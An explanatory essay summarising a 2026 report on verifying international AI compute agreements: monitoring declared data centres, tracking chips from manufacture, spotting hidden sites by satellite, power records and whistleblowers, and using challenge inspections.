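*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) divides the problem into three tasks for inspectors: stopping monitored sites from breaking the rules, tracking new chips until they reach a monitored site, and finding existing chips that nobody is monitoring. It compares eight proposals for AI agreements and finds that most of the detail concerns monitored sites, while two include no method of finding hidden chips.

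### Why the search gets harder fastest

Koopmanschap and Barten argue that as the compute needed for a violation falls, finding hidden chips will become impractical before monitoring known sites or tracking new chips does. At a monitored site, inspectors know about each chip, so a lower limit doesn't make any one chip harder to watch. If doubts remain, they can insist that the operator switch the site off. New chips are fairly easy to track because so few companies can make them. TSMC in Taiwan produces almost all the most advanced processors, three firms make the specialised memory they use, and only ASML in the Netherlands makes the machines that print the finest circuits. As a last resort, governments could halt production.

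A search has no such last resort. The smaller a hidden site is, the more it looks like an ordinary building, and the more ordinary buildings there are to rule out.

This argument is about which task gets harder fastest, and it provides little evidence about which ones anyone can do today. Koopmanschap and Barten leave out how the United States and China would check each other's enforcement. Nobody has shown how to verify training at a declared site run by a hostile state. Chinese factories also make AI chips, so American inspectors would need access to those factories. But the ranking seems right, because engineers can improve a network tap or a chip register, whereas a sharper photograph won't help much if a small data centre looks like a supermarket.

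The proposals with a firm limit on training runs set it at 10^24 to 10^27 operations. The table uses Shavit's estimate for the H100 and assumes about one kilowatt of power per chip.

| Limit on a training run | H100s needed to reach it in a year | Power needed |
|---|---|---|
| 10^27 operations | 31,400 | 31 MW |
| 10^26 | 3,140 | 3 MW |
| 10^25 | 314 | 0.3 MW |
| 10^24 | 31 | 0.03 MW |

A cheating party would need a large industrial site to break the loosest limit within a year, but only a room to break the strictest, which is in MIRI's draft agreement.

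### Counting the world's chips

Koopmanschap and Barten take their chip count from Epoch AI, a research group that publishes data on the world's largest AI data centres.

| | Chips | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier AI chips worldwide | 20.2 million | 100% |
| Traced to the company that owns them | 15.7 million | 78% |
| Attributed to China | 1.12 million | 6% |
| Other owners, some of them unknown | 3.36 million | 17% |
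| In data centres that Epoch had identified | About 3 million | 15% |

Epoch looked only for large sites that it could confirm from public sources, and it had none of a government's spies, spy satellites or legal powers, so the last row does not mean that 85% of the world's AI chips were hidden. It has since found many more sites, and Epoch AI's *Methodology* estimates that by 3 December 2026 its database covered 46% of the world's AI computing capacity (90% confidence interval 30% to 79%). Most of the sites are in the United States, where permits and company statements are easier to get than in many other countries.

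Koopmanschap and Barten expect that further tracing would leave about a million chips without a known owner, and they treat this as a rough upper limit on the largest hidden cluster. A hidden cluster could be larger, because a chip with a known owner can still be in an unknown place, and a company that owns chips may be helping a government cheat. The records are more useful for checking declarations. If the records showed 1.12 million chips in China and China declared only a million, it would have to explain the other 120,000.

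Supply records also have large gaps. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that by the end of 2025 smugglers had brought computing power equal to 660,000 H100s (90% interval 290,000 to 1.6 million) into China, in violation of American export controls. That is about 3% of the world's stock. Publicly alleged cases add up to just under 300,000, and the estimate is higher mainly because Epoch assumes that most smuggling never comes to light. Smuggled chips aren't necessarily hidden from a treaty inspector, since selling them is legal inside China and the government could declare them. But records that don't show where so many chips went could not prove that a declaration was complete.

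The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, is more optimistic about tracing. Its *Introducing Plan A* (2026) proposes a joint US-Chinese system of monitored data centres and estimates that the two governments could find 98.5% of existing chips. On the count above, the missing 1.5% would be about 303,000 chips. The group calculates that a secret programme with only that share would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. *Additional research for Plan A* acknowledges "substantial uncertainty" about covert projects and says that the group's members had different intuitions.

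Whether 1.5% is tolerable depends on the agreement's purpose. If each side mainly fears falling behind, the secret programme would be competing with a legal industry that has 65 times as many chips. If the agreement bans a dangerous capability altogether, no legal industry would be ahead of the cheat, and 303,000 H100s could complete a run of 10^25 operations in about nine hours.

### What satellites can show

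AI chips turn nearly all their electricity into heat, so a large data centre needs a lot of cooling equipment, usually on the roof or beside the building. Analysts also look for rows of backup generators and an electrical substation. The cooling is the most distinctive of these signs, but it stands out less at smaller sites.

| Size in H100-equivalents | Power | Typical cooling | Similar buildings |
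|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers | Few of the same size |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers | Hospitals, hotels, supermarkets |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | Ordinary air-conditioning units on a 12-metre container | Almost any commercial building |

An H100-equivalent is the computing power of one H100, a unit that lets analysts add up different kinds of chip. The 10,000 in the first row would fit in a building of roughly 2,000 square metres. In the United States, only 3% of commercial buildings of up to about 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, so an array of towers beside a 2,000-square-metre building stands out.

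The claim that satellites can reliably find sites above 10 MW comes from Joshua Clymer's *Data Center Classifier* (2025), a program for recognising data centres. Koopmanschap and Barten report that it found every site above 10 MW in its test sample and missed all four below, which drew 0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 MW. The sample had no sites between 3.2 and 10 MW, so 10 MW is a round number rather than a measured limit. The perfect score on large sites is also weaker evidence than it sounds, because a program that misses 14% of them would still find 20 out of 20 about 5% of the time.

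The estimate also assumes that nobody is hiding the site. Koopmanschap and Barten think inspectors could not rule out a deliberately concealed site of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, although one at the upper end would be hard to hide. They acknowledge that the 10 MW figure rests on a single study and that intelligence agencies may do better.

Even some ordinary commercial sites lack the expected signs. Epoch AI notes that Amazon's standard data centre has no obvious fans outside, yet can house tens of thousands of its Trainium AI chips. Epoch expects this design to become less practical as chips draw more power.

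Once analysts know where a site is, they can use overhead images to estimate its size and tell whether it is in use. At a Google building in Omaha, Epoch AI counted seven cooling towers with two fans each and estimated their capacity at 210.5 MW, which almost exactly matched a permit. Epoch's *CoreWeave Chester VA* describes how analysts judged that a building was in use because coloured blurs on its cooling fans suggested the blades were turning. Inspectors could use such methods to catch a declared site that is much larger than its owner says. But the estimates can be wrong. Epoch first put a Microsoft site in Wisconsin at an unrealistic 1.5 GW because it had mistaken the type of cooling.

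More efficient chips will let a cheat do more without using more power. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* estimates that the whole campus has 199,000 H100-equivalents on 237 MW, and projects 904,000 on 395 MW by the third quarter of 2028. At those ratios, a 10 MW site would hold about 8,400 H100-equivalents now and 22,900 in 2028. If the compute needed for a given capability also halved each year, the site could do about 11 times as much in 2028 as today.

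A cheat could also spread the chips out, because developers are finding ways to train one model across distant sites with slow connections between them. Splitting 10,000 chips among ten buildings makes each building harder to recognise, but gives inspectors ten buildings to find. If they had a 5% chance of finding each one, independently of the others, they would have about a 40% chance of finding at least one.

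### Electricity and other signals

A data centre draws power steadily day and night, whereas demand in most commercial buildings rises and falls. An electricity company would notice a new steady load of 10 MW, but smelters, chemical plants and cryptocurrency mines have similar loads. The US government has identified 137 cryptocurrency mines in the United States. A 0.1 MW load would not stand out. An estimated 10,000 to 30,000 data centres worldwide are at least that size, and many more shops and cold stores use as much power.

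Inspectors would also need the utility's records, which a cheating government could withhold or falsify. A site with its own power supply might not appear in them. Power records are therefore more useful for helping an honest government find a private violator than for exposing a cheating government.

Intercepted communications would also reveal little, because most of the traffic in a training run stays inside the building. Sensors that pick up vibrations from cooling equipment might reveal an underground site, but they have to be nearby. Inspectors could therefore use them to confirm a suspicion about a particular site, but not to search a whole country.

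### Following a chip from the factory

If inspectors could follow every new chip, they would need to search for hidden chips only once, when the agreement began. In the system Koopmanschap and Barten describe, inspectors would track each chip from fabrication through testing and packaging to installation in a monitored data centre. The parties would normally refuse any transfer outside the system.

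Chips that a state hid before tracking began would remain a problem for years. At one American supercomputing centre, staff replaced about 0.45% of comparable chips a year because of faults. At that rate, a hidden stock of 10,000 chips would lose about 45 a year, though newer chips would gradually make the rest less valuable.

American export controls already require some tracking. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) assesses ten methods that the responsible US agency, the Bureau of Industry and Security, could put into practice within about a year. Exporters and officials already use some of them, including checks on customers and visits to data centres. But chips often pass through server makers, distributors and many small resellers, any of which can forge a document. The paper rates document checks as not very effective on their own.

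Comparing the number of chips a company has bought with the number at its sites can reveal that some are unaccounted for. Bloomberg reported that Megaspeed, a cloud company based in Singapore, had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors, while Nvidia counted about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. The difference does not prove smuggling, but investigators can ask where the other roughly 50,000 processors are.

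Inspectors can also be deceived during a visit. In 2026 American prosecutors charged three men linked to the server maker Super Micro with conspiring to smuggle chips to China. The indictment alleges that they showed inspectors non-working replica servers, with manufacturers' labels and serial numbers, in place of the real ones. One of the men allegedly posed as an assistant from a local law firm during the inspection. Avellar and Grunewald want companies to submit the names and credentials of their representatives before a visit. On arrival, inspectors should check the people they meet against those credentials, examine labels for signs of tampering, and make sure the equipment works.

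A cheaper method is to ask owners to send in some of their chips. Officials would choose serial numbers at random and give the owner 24 to 48 hours to send those chips to a nearby American embassy or similar office. If an owner had diverted 10% of its chips, 22 requests would have a 90% chance of including at least one diverted chip. The owner might send a fake chip or one with a false serial number, so the receiving staff would need to know how to detect both. Under a treaty, China is very unlikely to send its chips to an American embassy, but both sides could agree on a jointly run office.

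Chips could also help to prove their location. A trusted server sends a chip a message, and the chip signs its reply with a secret key. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so if the round trip takes ten milliseconds, the chip must be within 1,000 kilometres of the server. A cheat can add a delay, but that only makes the chip seem farther away. A greater danger is that someone extracts the chip's key or takes over the trusted server. Developers have built a basic version for the H100, and Nvidia is working on its own. In March 2026 a US House committee approved a bill to require location checks on exported AI chips.

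A chip in a hidden data centre would not reply. Inspectors would then have to work out whether it was broken, in a warehouse or in use somewhere else. One missing reply means little, but missing replies from 3,000 chips that went to the same buyer are a reason to investigate.

Trade and procurement records can reveal even small purchases. C4ADS (2026), a research nonprofit, used Chinese government records to identify Chinese universities and research institutes that had bought at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips. It also found 50 shipments that had passed through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and China. Such work can uncover cheats who leave a paper trail, but usually months or years after the sale.

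Knowing where a chip is doesn't reveal who is using it. Carnegie Endowment (2026) reports that Alibaba and ByteDance have trained models on Nvidia chips in Southeast Asian data centres, and that Tencent arranged access to 15,000 Nvidia B200 chips through a Japanese cloud company. American law generally allows such rentals. Even if each B200 were no faster than an H100, 15,000 of them could complete a training run of 10^25 operations in about eight days. An agreement between two states would therefore also have to cover computing they rent elsewhere, and cloud companies would have to identify their customers.

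### People who know

Builders, electricians, engineers and AI researchers would all have to work on a hidden data centre, and any of them might talk. If 200 people knew about it and each had an independent 1% chance of reporting it in a given year, inspectors would have an 87% chance of hearing about it that year. If only 20 people knew, the chance would be 18%. Smaller sites are harder to find partly because they need fewer people.

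Severe punishment has the same effect. If it cut each person's chance of speaking from 1% to 0.1%, a secret shared by 200 people would be as safe as one shared by 20. The real chance of a leak could be lower still, because people who see a colleague arrested become afraid together.

Legal protection means little if the government promising it is the one cheating. A witness would need a way to reach the inspectors without going through an employer or the police, and a safe place abroad for close relatives as well. Inspectors could pay a reward outside the country, but it would be no use to someone who can't leave. Baker and colleagues include protection from state suppression among the problems whistleblower programmes must solve. The defectors who exposed Soviet biological weapons work show that such witnesses can come forward, but inspectors can't rely on this happening.

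Rewards for tips also attract false reports, and a rival government could plant one to get its inspectors into a sensitive building. Before acting on a tip, inspectors should ask for details they can check, such as the date of a delivery or the position of a power cable.

Inspectors could interview people who haven't volunteered, choosing them from payrolls or construction records, questioning them separately and comparing their answers. In a state that punishes disclosure, witnesses would be unlikely to answer honestly with an official in the room, and even a private interview can put them at risk if only a few people could have known the answer. Inspectors could protect their sources by interviewing many people at each site, including those who know nothing. They may learn more from contradictory answers about working hours or electricity use than from asking directly about a secret project.

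Intelligence agencies may hear of a violation before inspectors do. An American official said that the Chinese developer DeepSeek had trained a model on Nvidia's best chip despite the export ban, according to ARY News' *China's DeepSeek trained AI model on Nvidia's best chip despite US ban*. Other governments can't check such a claim without seeing the evidence or visiting the site.

### From suspicion to inspection

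Several weak clues may together justify a visit. Suppose a particular building has a 1% chance of being a hidden AI site. Satellite images then show unusually large chillers, and customs records show a delivery of servers to the company that owns it. If each clue is ten times as common at hidden AI sites as at ordinary buildings, and the two are independent, the chance rises to about 50%. That is high enough to justify requesting a short-notice inspection, but too low to support an accusation.

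Smaller sites would need shorter notice periods. Under the chemical weapons rules, a state can keep inspectors out of an undeclared site for up to five days. A container with 100 chips could leave by lorry within hours. The owner of a 10 MW site could also remove the chips in five days, but would find it much harder to remove the substation, heavy cables and cooling plant.

Once inside, inspectors could find out whether the building held AI chips, how many there were and whether they were on the register. They could check a random sample of serial numbers, have working chips authenticate with their secret keys, and compare the number of chips with the power supply. They would not need to see any data, so managed access could protect the host's other secrets.

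Inspectors would find it much harder to establish what the chips had been used for. An undeclared site would have no network taps or stored fingerprints from before the visit, and the owner could have erased the records and moved a finished model elsewhere. A large undeclared stock of chips should therefore be a violation of the agreement whatever the owner used them for, just as an untagged missile would be.

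An empty hall with 10 MW of new cooling would not prove a violation, but inspectors could ask the owner which chips the hall was meant for, then check whether those chips were where the owner said.
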